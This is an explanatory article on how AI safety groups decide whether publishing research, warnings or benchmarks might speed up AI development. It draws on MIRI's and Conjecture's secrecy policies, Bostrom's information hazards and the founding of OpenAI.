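# How AI safety organisations try to avoid speeding up AI through what they say and publish

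## The norm against speeding up AI and where it came from

Some AI safety organisations limit what they publish because they fear that their findings and warnings could make powerful AI arrive sooner. They follow a norm that people who think a technology may be catastrophic should not help to speed up its arrival. No law or professional code requires this, and the people who accept the norm disagree about how broadly it applies.

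METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, faced a decision of this kind in early 2025. Its staff had timed skilled people on multi-step tasks and given AI models the same tasks. They found that the length of task the models could handle was doubling roughly every seven months, as METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, describes in the interview *The most important graph in AI right now*. Governments could use that trend to prepare, but investors could also use it as a reason to fund further AI development. METR published the result in March 2025, and investors have since cited the trend. *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), written by someone who had built one of METR's test tasks, argues tentatively that work of this sort has on balance raised the danger, but concedes that governments do seem to learn from it.

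AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI of a given power exists, and to shorten them is to make that AI arrive sooner. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research tries to make them able to do more. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The reasoning behind the norm is that nobody yet knows how to align very powerful AI and finding out will take time, so anything that brings such AI closer leaves less time for alignment research. The harm a message or result does in this way is its acceleration cost. Something with an acceleration cost can still be worth publishing, as may be true of METR's graph.

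The term "safety organisations" covers non-profit research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, evaluators such as METR, and campaigners who want governments to restrain AI development. People disagree about whether it should also cover companies founded with a safety mission. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ alignment researchers and say they are concerned about catastrophe, but they also build some of the most capable AI in the world. A critic may fairly doubt that a firm slows anything down by keeping a paper private while selling its AI.

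### The case for wanting more time

One of the fullest early arguments against speeding up AI concerned economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked whether a decent person should hope for the world economy to grow more slowly. "FAI" is Friendly AI, the name he then used for AI that reliably keeps to humane goals. He pictured a race between Friendly AI and unfriendly AI. He thought work on Friendly AI was mathematical and serial, with each insight depending on the one before, while unfriendly AI could be built by combining the work of many teams and using raw computing power. Growth supplies more teams and more computers, so he argued that it helps unfriendly AI more. "I wish I had more time, not less", he wrote, and he preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which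 it was due in 2035.

The argument depends on alignment being harder to speed up than capabilities. Suppose that at today's pace each needs another thirty years. If a boom doubles the speed of both, each takes fifteen, and they still finish at the same time. But suppose the boom halves the time for capabilities and cuts the time for alignment by only a third, because much of alignment work can't be divided among more researchers. Capabilities then take fifteen years and alignment twenty, so powerful AI exists for five years before anyone knows how to align it. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), which Soares wrote as head of MIRI, relies on a similar premise, that researchers can clear up some confusions about alignment only after they have cleared up others.

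One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that science already has institutions, such as peer review, that let many people share naturally serial work, so extra researchers might help alignment almost as much as they help capabilities. Another reader thought there was less than a one per cent chance that all the claims in his argument were true. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by breaking one path to it into many steps and leaving out the other paths. Several readers thought that a stagnant economy would make societies more cutthroat and less willing to listen to cautious people. That is a good objection to wishing for recessions, but a weak one to holding back a training method, which makes nobody poorer or angrier. The objection about serial work does apply to holding back a method, and the claim it disputes is still the weakest part of the argument.

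Most releases by safety groups speed up both safety work and AI in general to some degree. One commenter held that even an innovation that sped up Friendly AI twice as much as AI in general would probably be a bad idea, unless Friendly AI required it. If "twice as much" means saving two years rather than one, this standard is too strict, because Friendly AI still gains a year on AI in general. The same commenter added that the safety field was then so small that a modest gain in its money or influence should matter more than a large change in the pace of everything else. Anyone who takes this second point seriously will publish a good deal.

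People who want more time may still want powerful AI to be built eventually. Soares wrote that never building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) would be a tragedy on the scale of extinction. Delay also has dangers. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence *early*, because AI far cleverer than people could help against other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, that humanity would otherwise face without it. On that view, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk that other threats add during that year.

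### Information hazards

The same article by Bostrom introduced "differential technological development", the idea of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Applying this idea to publishing requires some account of how information does harm, and *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways it can. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper does not assess how common or serious such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness, so the catalogue cannot settle whether a particular piece of work should be published.

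Several of its entries bear on AI:

- A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- An *idea hazard* needs no details. The thought that fission could power a bomb may be all that a capable team requires, and so may a bare demonstration that the thing is possible.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something already public. Anyone looking for a powerful technique faces a long search, and emphasis shortens it.
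- A *development hazard* arises when progress in a field leads to new technological, organisational or economic powers with bad consequences, even with no enemy in view. Bostrom's example is the physics that preceded the atomic bomb.

The development hazard is the closest of these to the fear of speeding up AI. (Bostrom also lists an "artificial intelligence hazard", but he means the danger from a clever program itself.) The attention hazard is the awkward one for people who issue warnings, because it means they can't defend themselves simply by saying that everybody already knew.

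Bostrom also saw that secrecy can backfire. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Nonlinear, a charity incubator, compiled a digest of writing on information hazards, which relays the observation that most accounts of such backfires repeat the same ten or so examples, while successful suppression goes unseen and can't be counted. The digest also gives a simpler argument for caution, which is that a group can release a secret later but can hardly make a published fact secret again.

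People disagree about what the shortened word "infohazard" should mean. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, wanted to keep it for information that a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He wanted a different word for information that each hearer might profit from but that society as a whole would prefer nobody knew, such as a cheap recipe for nuclear weapons. He worried that the first kind had given "infohazard" mystical overtones, which would carry over to what is really just a reason for secrecy. He considered "sociohazard" for the second kind and settled on "exfohazard". One reader answered that people in biodefence still used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and should be left to it, and that the rarer kind, information that harms the person who learns it, needed a new name instead.

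People still use the term in both senses, but in AI they nearly always mean the collective one. An engineer who learns a better way to train models benefits from it, so nobody can expect engineers to avoid learning such methods.

### What a group can hold back

A safety group can withhold a research result, such as a method for explaining what happens inside a neural network, if publishing it might also help engineers build stronger networks. Soares called alignment and capabilities work close neighbours because the same result can help with both, and he thought many alignment insights should be treated with suspicion until someone has shown them to be harmless.

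METR's graph, which measures existing AI systems, shows how far AI has come and how fast it is advancing, but not how to build more capable systems. Readers may respond with investment, regulation or alarm. A public message, such as an open letter or a forecast, need not contain any new finding, and its effect depends on how many people start to care about AI, and which people. In Bostrom's terms, a research result is mostly a data or idea hazard, whereas a measurement or a message is mostly an attention hazard. A group can therefore be strict about one kind of publication and relaxed about another without contradicting itself, and several groups take this approach.

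This restraint is voluntary and binds only those who adopt it. If another team would publish the same method three months later, withholding it delays publication by three months at most. A slowdown imposed by law or treaty would bind every developer, but governments would have to agree to it and enforce it. Bostrom doubted in 2002 that any ban on a commercially attractive technology could be fully effective, which is partly why he hoped instead to change the pace and order of inventions.

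People confuse trying not to speed up AI with campaigning to halt it because the same fear motivates both, but the two can conflict. A campaign for a binding halt has to tell the public and politicians how powerful AI may soon become, which might attract investors. MIRI kept research to itself for years, but its main proposal in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) was worldwide coordination to prevent the creation of powerful AGI, which it cannot pursue without speaking publicly.

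### From 2000 to the disputes after ChatGPT

According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had given up that assumption, and the institute turned to the problem now known as alignment.

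The institute was already arguing about openness when Bostrom's catalogue appeared in 2011. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director around then, asked that year which open problems were safe to discuss and which might be dangerous, and he returned to the question in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series on strategy. He also told readers in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he talked "almost non-stop" inside the institute about the need to publish its research, since outsiders who saw none of it might suspect that it lacked rigour. Yudkowsky hesitated to write even a blog post collecting his ideas for raising economic growth, because he disliked attempting things that would leave everyone worse off if they worked. Anna Salamon, a board member, said in Soares's update that the institute's researchers later checked "paranoidly" that a theory of how to assign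 probabilities to mathematical statements was not dangerous before they released it. She added that the theory had no practical engineering in it at all.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would from then on keep most of its results internal unless someone decided to release them. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), described MIRI as the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, thought the step was useful, if only because others could observe its consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published.

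Three months later OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote convincing fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that OpenAI feared misuse, and that it released the whole model that November after the expected harms did not appear. Histories of the norm often include this episode, even though the motive was not to avoid speeding up AI. Misuse is still the usual reason companies hold models back. *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes the recent restrictions on Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind to worries about hacking and biology. Fear of speeding up rivals is also suggested as a motive, but more often by outsiders who are guessing. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered it as one of several possible reasons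 Anthropic had kept an internal model unreleased.

Several posts on the subject appeared in July 2022. The *Information Hazards* topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, lists Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "infohazard" on the 15th, John Wentworth's *Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research* on the 27th, and *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which sets out the secrecy rules of Conjecture, then a young alignment company, on the 29th.

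After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could see for themselves what language models did, so keeping quiet about AI in general had less benefit. In December, Grace (2022) asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* why people who feared disastrous AI systems gave so little thought to preventing anyone from building them. During 2023, MIRI shifted much of its effort to communicating with the general public. Meanwhile, researchers on LessWrong debated whether interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, might do harm, and whether people should keep quiet about things that others consider dangerous but they themselves do not.

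Opinions now range from favouring near-total silence to favouring open publication. MIRI's 2018 rule is close to the silent end, and Conjecture's policy is similar but more elaborate. Many researchers decide case by case, publishing what seems to help alignment more than capabilities and showing the rest to a few colleagues. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a team called ARC Evals, favours more openness. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) defends sharing what language models can do. EleutherAI, an open-source research collective with close ties to Conjecture, continued to work in public after Conjecture restricted what it shared.

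## Tracing how a warning or a research result could speed up AI

A warning or research result speeds up AI only if someone hears of it, does something they would otherwise have done later or never, and has enough money, skill or authority for this to make powerful AI arrive sooner. This is true however alarming it looks to the people who wrote it. A group deciding whether to hold something back therefore needs to identify who would act on it and what they would do, because "this might shorten timelines" is too vague to check.

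A warning or research result could speed up AI by drawing attention to the field, giving engineers a technique, or setting them a target.

### Attention

Suppose a charity warns the defence minister of a mid-sized country that AI could decide wars within ten years and that nobody knows how to control it. The minister remembers only the claim about wars, and a few months later the government budgets two billion dollars for a national AI laboratory. The charity may have brought powerful AI closer, even though it told the minister nothing about how to build it.

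In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, described how a warning about AI could speed up its development. In his story, someone who wants a friend to worry about AI has two points to make: AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes, and building it hastily could be dangerous. The speaker starts with the first point because the friend won't care about the danger without believing that AI could be so powerful. Unfortunately, the first point is also easier to understand. The friend leaves believing it but hasn't yet taken in the danger, and so tries to make sure that the right people or the right country build powerful AI first.

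Karnofsky explained the friend's reaction by contrasting a "competition" frame with a "caution" frame. People in the competition frame care most about who develops powerful AI first, because the leading country or company may make many of the decisions about how the world changes. They want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or faster progress at companies whose managers seem wise. People in the caution frame see the race itself as the main danger, because AI with its own goals could defeat everyone, including its builders, and people racing for power could permanently impose their values. They want rival powers to trust each other more, companies to think harder before they publish or build larger systems, and investors and governments to stop pouring money into AI.

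Karnofsky thought both frames had merit, but they often lead to opposite recommendations, and he expected people to overrate competition by default. Warning that AI is dangerous doesn't prevent this, because calling it dangerous also suggests that it is powerful and important.

He worried most about people in and around governments, especially those who work on national security. He thought government culture was preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries, and much less interested in threats a country shares with the whole world, such as pandemics. Officials who think this way may hear that AI is dangerous and conclude that their own country should build it first. They can also spend public money on building it, and rival governments may do the same.

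Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this story play out in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples. He was well placed to see them, but nobody else can check them or count the people who heard the same warnings and became more careful. Officials do sometimes hear the argument for caution. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article calling for a total halt to the development of powerful AI, and it came up at a White House press briefing, according to TIME (2023). The article clearly did not argue that America should build such AI first, though a mention at a briefing is much less than a change in policy.

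This chain of events can fail to speed up AI in several ways. The minister may have been about to fund the laboratory anyway, after hearing that a neighbouring country had one. The laboratory may recruit its staff from stronger companies and slow those companies down. It may never come near the front of the field, and then it will not affect when the most powerful systems appear unless its existence makes the leaders hurry. The effect also shrinks as more people come to know about AI. An investor who hears now that AI might transform the world learns much less than one who heard it in 2010.

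### Did warnings help to create the leading AI companies?

The strongest historical case for the attention route is the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* includes The New York Times' one-line summary that the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it. The newspaper's own feature, *Ego, Fear and Money*, draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, and gives ambition and money as motives alongside fear.

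DT Next reports that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits him with a role in introducing them to their first funder. The founders were already trying to build advanced AI, so this is not a case of a warning prompting people to build it. Yudkowsky was presumably able to make the introduction because he had spent a decade talking and writing about AI. A community that forms around a dangerous technology can connect people who want to build it with people who can fund it. Nobody knows whether DeepMind would have found another backer without the introduction, or how much later.

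There is much more evidence about OpenAI. Elon Musk, who founded it with Sam Altman and others in 2015, later sued it, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others that OpenAI released itself. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some sort of non-profit to ensure that the technology belonged to the world.

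Altman sounds much like the friend in Karnofsky's story, but he hadn't missed the argument for caution. He had considered stopping AI development and decided that it couldn't work. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the project. In the same email he suggested waiting until the project was under way before releasing a letter about regulation, and Musk replied that he agreed on everything. Explaining the danger better may therefore not be enough to prevent such reactions. Altman would also have needed some reason to think that other developers could be persuaded to stop.

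Once the founders had decided to compete, they competed hard. Musk wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff large counter-offers, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In January 2016 a correspondent had warned him that giving AI away might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, answered that OpenAI should share less of its science as AI came closer but that sharing everything was right for the time being, at least for recruitment, and nobody in the exchange suggested not building AI.

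The founders wrote these emails at the time, long before they were trying to win a lawsuit, so the emails are better evidence than later recollections. But they are only a selection, and OpenAI chose some of them. They show that the founders started OpenAI partly because they feared Google and believed AI was coming regardless. They show less about where that fear came from. Altman's first email mentions Google but doesn't mention anyone who had written about the risks of AI.

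Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said that he had explained his fears to President Obama in 2015, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* adds that he turned to AI more intently after his meetings with Obama and Google failed to address its risks. If that is right, Musk issued warnings, saw no result, and then helped to build what he had warned about. The person who speeds up AI may therefore be one of the people delivering the warning, though safety groups tend to imagine a stranger misreading it.

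There are reasons to discount this account. Musk was describing events from eleven years earlier while seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and he acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had simply lost a power struggle. The verdict doesn't help decide between the two accounts. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure.

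In a tweet early in 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky with having "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and added that he might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that this could be trolling, and it was unkind to Yudkowsky, who said he had cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation. The tweet is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe when so many engineers have worked on AI directly. Altman has also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. This narrower claim is more useful because Altman took part in that decision.

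Altman's other recollections of founding OpenAI make Yudkowsky's influence believable. According to Fortune (2025), he told Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the founders came very close to not starting OpenAI and that the decision was "kind of coin flippy". One writer's influence could have tipped a decision that close, but so could many other things. The doubts Altman recalled were that AGI seemed a pipe dream and that DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. Yudkowsky's work may have eased the first doubt by treating AGI as something that would really happen, even though he meant to frighten people.

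Fear of catastrophe influenced the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI after disagreeing with Altman and other executives about several things, including how seriously to take the possibility that AI might devastate civilisation. But they were already building advanced AI at OpenAI, so the first effect of their departure was to split one team into two. Two companies can raise more money than one and can push each other to move faster. A company whose founders fear catastrophe may also do safety work that its rival would have neglected.

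Even if warnings did help to create all three companies, they brought powerful AI sooner only if nobody else would have moved as fast without the warnings. Facebook was bidding for the best researchers although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed the warnings. The emails include a list of salaries from February 2016, which records a spoken offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory to one of OpenAI's founding researchers. That April, a New York Times journalist told Musk's office that Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical".

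Some critics of the safety community answer that researchers who said they were worried about AI risk led the scaling up of OpenAI's GPT models. These critics think that without those researchers there might have been no product like ChatGPT, and the race that followed ChatGPT also brought heavy investment in AI chips. Their opponents reply that if the work had started later, progress would have been faster because computers would have been cheaper, and the leading companies would have cared less about the risks. Neither view can be tested directly. Fear of AI very probably contributed to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Yudkowsky probably had some influence on OpenAI and DeepMind, but the evidence doesn't show by how many months or years this sped up AI.

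Karnofsky considered and rejected the argument that raising awareness had done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI. He imagined that without such efforts there would be almost no awareness of the major risks and almost no community working on them. He allowed that this world might have more time left before dangerous AI, but still thought it worse on balance. He offered no figures for this judgement, and he compared all the warnings with none. A group can decide against briefing one more minister without losing the whole safety community, so that briefing could be a mistake even if Karnofsky is right about warnings in general.

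### Technique

A safety result can also speed up AI by helping developers who already believe AI matters. For example, a safety team might find that a language model contradicts itself in long answers because one part of the network loses track of what came earlier, and publish this to help others catch models that mislead their users. An engineer at an AI company could then use the paper to change the training so that this part keeps track for longer. The company's next model could carry out longer tasks as a result, even though the safety team wrote nothing about making models more capable.

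Some papers contain a useful method, while others only prompt readers to think of it. A group can report its main finding without including code or exact settings, but readers can still take the finding as a hint about where to look. In Bostrom's terms, the code is a data hazard and the hint is an idea hazard.

In a forum post about the trade-offs of speeding up AI, Hobbhahn and Räuker describe several ways alignment work might do so by accident. Researchers who use the most advanced models may solve problems that other institutions haven't yet met. They may, for instance, find a more efficient way to train a model, or a better way to word its instructions or set up a cluster of chips. Even if they share this knowledge only with groups they trust, it may leak. Hobbhahn and Räuker are also wary of making models more powerful just to test safety methods on them. They compare this to gain-of-function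 research, in which biologists give a virus new abilities to study it.

Merely showing that something is feasible is an idea hazard too. Hobbhahn and Räuker cite EleutherAI's claim that more than 99 per cent of the damage from releasing GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, was done the moment the paper came out. The reasoning is sound enough, because training a very large model is expensive and might fail, and a company takes less of a risk if it knows somebody else has succeeded. But the percentage is a figure of speech, and EleutherAI had an interest in believing the claim because it was planning to release a similar model itself.

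To estimate how much safety research could speed up AI, Hobbhahn and Räuker searched one large archive for papers from 2021. They found 533 that matched a set of safety keywords, or between 1.1 and 1.5 per cent of the 35,000 to 47,000 papers on AI in general. If a safety paper helped capabilities as much as the average AI paper does, the whole safety field would account for only about a hundredth of progress. Hobbhahn and Räuker call the method imperfect, and they suspect that safety researchers, who are especially interested in the most advanced AI, may have an outsized effect. The average is also a poor guide for a group deciding whether to publish one finding, because most papers change very little and the group needs to know whether its finding is one of the rare exceptions.

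Many findings will never speed anything up. A method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, or it may use more computing power than it saves. The company may have already discovered it and not published it. Even if the engineer in the example gets a fix from the paper six months early, powerful AI will arrive less than six months sooner, because it depends on other improvements too.

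### Targets

A published measure gives developers a target, even when it includes no method for improving AI and no new evidence of AI's importance. Suppose a charity writes a test of whether an AI system can plan and run a chemistry experiment without help, hoping to warn regulators before such systems become dangerous. The best model scores 12 out of 100. Managers at a rival company set a goal of 40 for the year. Their engineers collect thousands of similar exercises, and an investor starts asking every start-up for its score.

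Managers can tell a team to raise a test score and check whether it has succeeded, which is harder to do if the goal is to make a model "more intelligent". Tests that a computer can mark are especially convenient, because engineers can have a model attempt thousands of problems and then train it on the successful attempts.

In mathematics, for example, developers have moved from one test to the next. A researcher at a leading AI company, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, recalled that in 2024 companies were still reporting results on grade-school problems when they released models. Those problems soon became too easy, as did a set of high-school problems called MATH. Developers then moved on to AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and then to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a model reached the gold-medal standard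 in 2025. Olympiad proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to mark, and the researcher called them the perfect challenge for the company's new techniques.

So developers use published tests to set themselves challenges and display their progress, but this doesn't show that the tests sped up progress. Companies wanted models that reason well whether or not anybody published a mathematics exam, and they can write their own tests. A new target may also draw engineers away from other work that would have strengthened AI just as much. The danger is greatest when a test measures something that customers would pay for and that developers had been neglecting or had no good way to measure. METR's graph shows how long a task AI can complete, which is close to what a buyer of AI labour wants. A company has little reason to seek a high score on a test of whether a model will help to make a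 nerve agent.

Engineers may also raise a score by training on near-copies of the questions, without making the model much better at anything else. In that case the charity hasn't brought powerful AI closer, but regulators can no longer rely on its test.

### Identifying the route

A single release can start more than one of these chains. A paper that introduces a test, explains why today's models fail it and predicts when they will pass could attract an investor, show an engineer what to repair and give a manager a goal. The group can separate these effects by asking about each part of the paper in turn:

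- Would anyone who controls money or policy learn from it that AI is more powerful, or closer, than they had thought? If so, it could speed up AI through attention. It helps to ask what that person would do after reading only the headline.
- Could an engineer with no interest in safety use it to build a stronger system, or guess from it what to try next? Then the route is technique. Somebody who has trained large models should answer this, since others may not recognise a useful hint.
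- Does it include a score that developers can calculate for their own systems, on a skill they have a reason to improve? Then it could become a target.

If the answer is no for every part, the group has little reason to withhold the paper for fear of speeding up AI. If any answer is yes, the group should ask whether the investor, engineer or manager would have done the same thing without the paper, how much later, and what else they would need. In May 2015 Altman already had the idea for OpenAI, but he still needed money and a small group of researchers. Much of the money came from Musk, and Google also wanted the researchers.

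## Setting rules for who may know what

Colleagues may well hear about a finding, and mention it to friends at other companies, before the researcher asks whether it could speed up AI. A group therefore needs rules for the period before anyone has judged the finding, covering who may hear about it, who can release it, and what happens if nobody decides anything. The two best-documented sets of rules are those of MIRI, announced in November 2018, and Conjecture, from July 2022. MIRI explained its reasons at length but described little procedure, while Conjecture published its procedure in detail, including advice about Google Docs.

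### MIRI's closed-by-default rule

In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", reversing the norm in most of science, where researchers publish their results unless they have a reason to withhold them. Soares explained that when MIRI did decide to release something, it would usually be because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI had begun a new line of research the year before, writing software to test its ideas about how minds and machines reason. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its settings little by little to reduce its errors. Soares wanted the alternative to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but much easier to understand and direct. He did not expect it to be faster or cheaper, or useful to engineers any time soon. Still, a group that feared speeding up AI would understandably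 hesitate to publish a new general method for training it.

Soares called the goal of this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. But it is hard to predict what else a clearer idea will make possible, and he illustrated this with two examples from mathematics.

One was interval arithmetic. Computers round their numbers, and the rounding errors can build up. In interval arithmetic, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, and calculates bounds for each result. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. Working out how to do this takes careful thought, but the method only guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed. It doesn't make calculations faster, so its inventor could safely tell everyone. If MIRI's insights turned out to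 be similar, Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible so that the people building AI would adopt them.

His other example was probability theory. Researchers relied on it heavily when they were discovering machine learning, and they still use it to think about their methods. Yet the theory itself can't recognise a cat in a photograph, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. The mathematicians who first worked out the odds in dice games could not have known that their work would help researchers discover machine learning. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, publishing them might do more harm than good.

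Soares thought either was plausible and that it would be very hard to tell in advance which was true, so he favoured delay, possibly for a very long time. He conceded that this worry matters less if powerful AI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to affect how companies build it. But people at MIRI disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. Companies have since built very capable AI largely by training bigger neural networks, so his concession now looks more important than it did in 2018.

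MIRI's researchers also had trouble thinking freely. Soares reported that many of them, himself included, flinched from having ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet thought through. MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside the group without a long process and everyone's support. Researchers said they thought more freely there and their discussions ranged more widely. Soares concluded that they had been avoiding a large area of thought, which might contain most of the deep ideas MIRI was looking for.

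The evidence for this is thin. The researchers were describing their own states of mind, they knew what the closed rooms were for, and being away from distractions such as email may also have helped. The claim is still believable, because these researchers had worried about whether a purely mathematical theory was dangerous. But researchers who had no fear of speeding up AI would not have held back in the first place, so the rule partly remedied a problem that the norm itself had created.

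The remedy was for MIRI to consider an idea's dangers only when someone wanted to release it. Previously, researchers felt obliged to consider the dangers of a new idea before telling a colleague, since anything shared inside MIRI might later go outside. Under the new rule they could tell colleagues at once, so sharing less with outsiders let them talk more openly with each other. The rule also saved time, because most ideas fail and researchers no longer had to check the failed ones for dangers.

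Some of MIRI's reasons had nothing to do with danger. Writing for outsiders takes time, and MIRI was in a hurry. Soares compared its current work to the laboratory notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but recorded it in hundreds of pages that few people could use. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in a few equations. Soares thought that most scientists lost little by waiting for the equations, and that engineers were not using MIRI's published theories anyway. He also mentioned start-up founders who find it easier to concentrate when they work in secret, though he did not consider focus a major reason on its own. These reasons suit MIRI because its research is unusually abstract. Even MIRI expected the rule to have substantial drawbacks, and a group whose results other safety researchers could use right away would lose much more by copying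 it.

MIRI also made exceptions. *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (Hubinger, 2019) explains that when Evan Hubinger joined as a researcher, he and MIRI agreed that his work would stay public by default. He thought that making AI safe would take the joint effort of a whole field, and he planned to publish anything that he didn't believe posed a meaningful risk. One commenter on his announcement thought that researchers should be able to publish without any bureaucracy if everyone on their research programme considered the work obviously fit to publish, and that the policy was there to help researchers, "not to annoy them". But the commenter also warned that people in machine learning have strong social reasons to publish, and expected many of them to call their work obviously safe on too little evidence.

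### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, a company in London led by Connor Leahy, trained and experimented on large AI models. Its staff were therefore more likely than MIRI's to discover something that another company could use immediately, and Conjecture assumed that some of them would. Its policy covered only information that could increase AI capabilities, not information that would merely embarrass the company.

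Every project had one of three levels:

- *Secret*: only the people on a written list could know about the project.
- *Private*: members of named groups could know about it, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another alignment organisation. They could not post about it on LessWrong or put it in a paper. Conjecture advised its staff to use this level sparingly because its boundaries were vague.
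- *Public*: anyone could know. Conjecture still asked staff to use some discretion, and it assumed that it could never take back anything it had made public.

Conjecture applied these levels to whole projects or collections of code and tried to avoid applying them to single ideas. One secret is easier to remember than a hundred, so Conjecture accepted that it would sometimes hide harmless details along with dangerous ones.

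Each secret or private project had an "access document", which listed who knew about it and which facts they could share more widely. Leahy was the "infohazard coordinator" and had access to every such project. Conjecture named three colleagues who would take over from him in turn. The coordinator's job was to answer questions about hazards and keep an overall picture of the company's work.

Suppose an engineer studying how a model stores facts notices a way to train it faster. She asks Leahy to open a secret project, and he must agree unless he can show why he shouldn't. They write down who knows and move her notes into a folder that only those people can open. From then on they discuss the project aloud where possible, because messages and documents leave traces. If she wants to bring in a colleague, she first asks the project leader and then tells all the current members, any of whom can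 object. Leahy settles any disagreement and can veto a newcomer even if the whole team approves. At a conference she may tell people that Conjecture has secret projects but not what they are. If a stranger describes an idea close to hers, she can listen but can't discuss her own work, even if they may never meet again.

All of a project's members and the coordinator had to agree before it could move from secret to private. Making a private project public required the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of a group of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth as the outside group, but had not confirmed anyone when it published the policy. Making public information secret again was a last resort, since removing it might draw attention to it.

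It was thus much easier to make a project secret than to lift the secrecy. One person could start a secret project almost at will, and one member could then keep it secret against everyone else's wishes. This imbalance makes sense for dangerous findings, because nobody can recall a publication, but it is a nuisance for harmless ones. The policy gave nobody the job of looking for secret projects that had turned out to be harmless.

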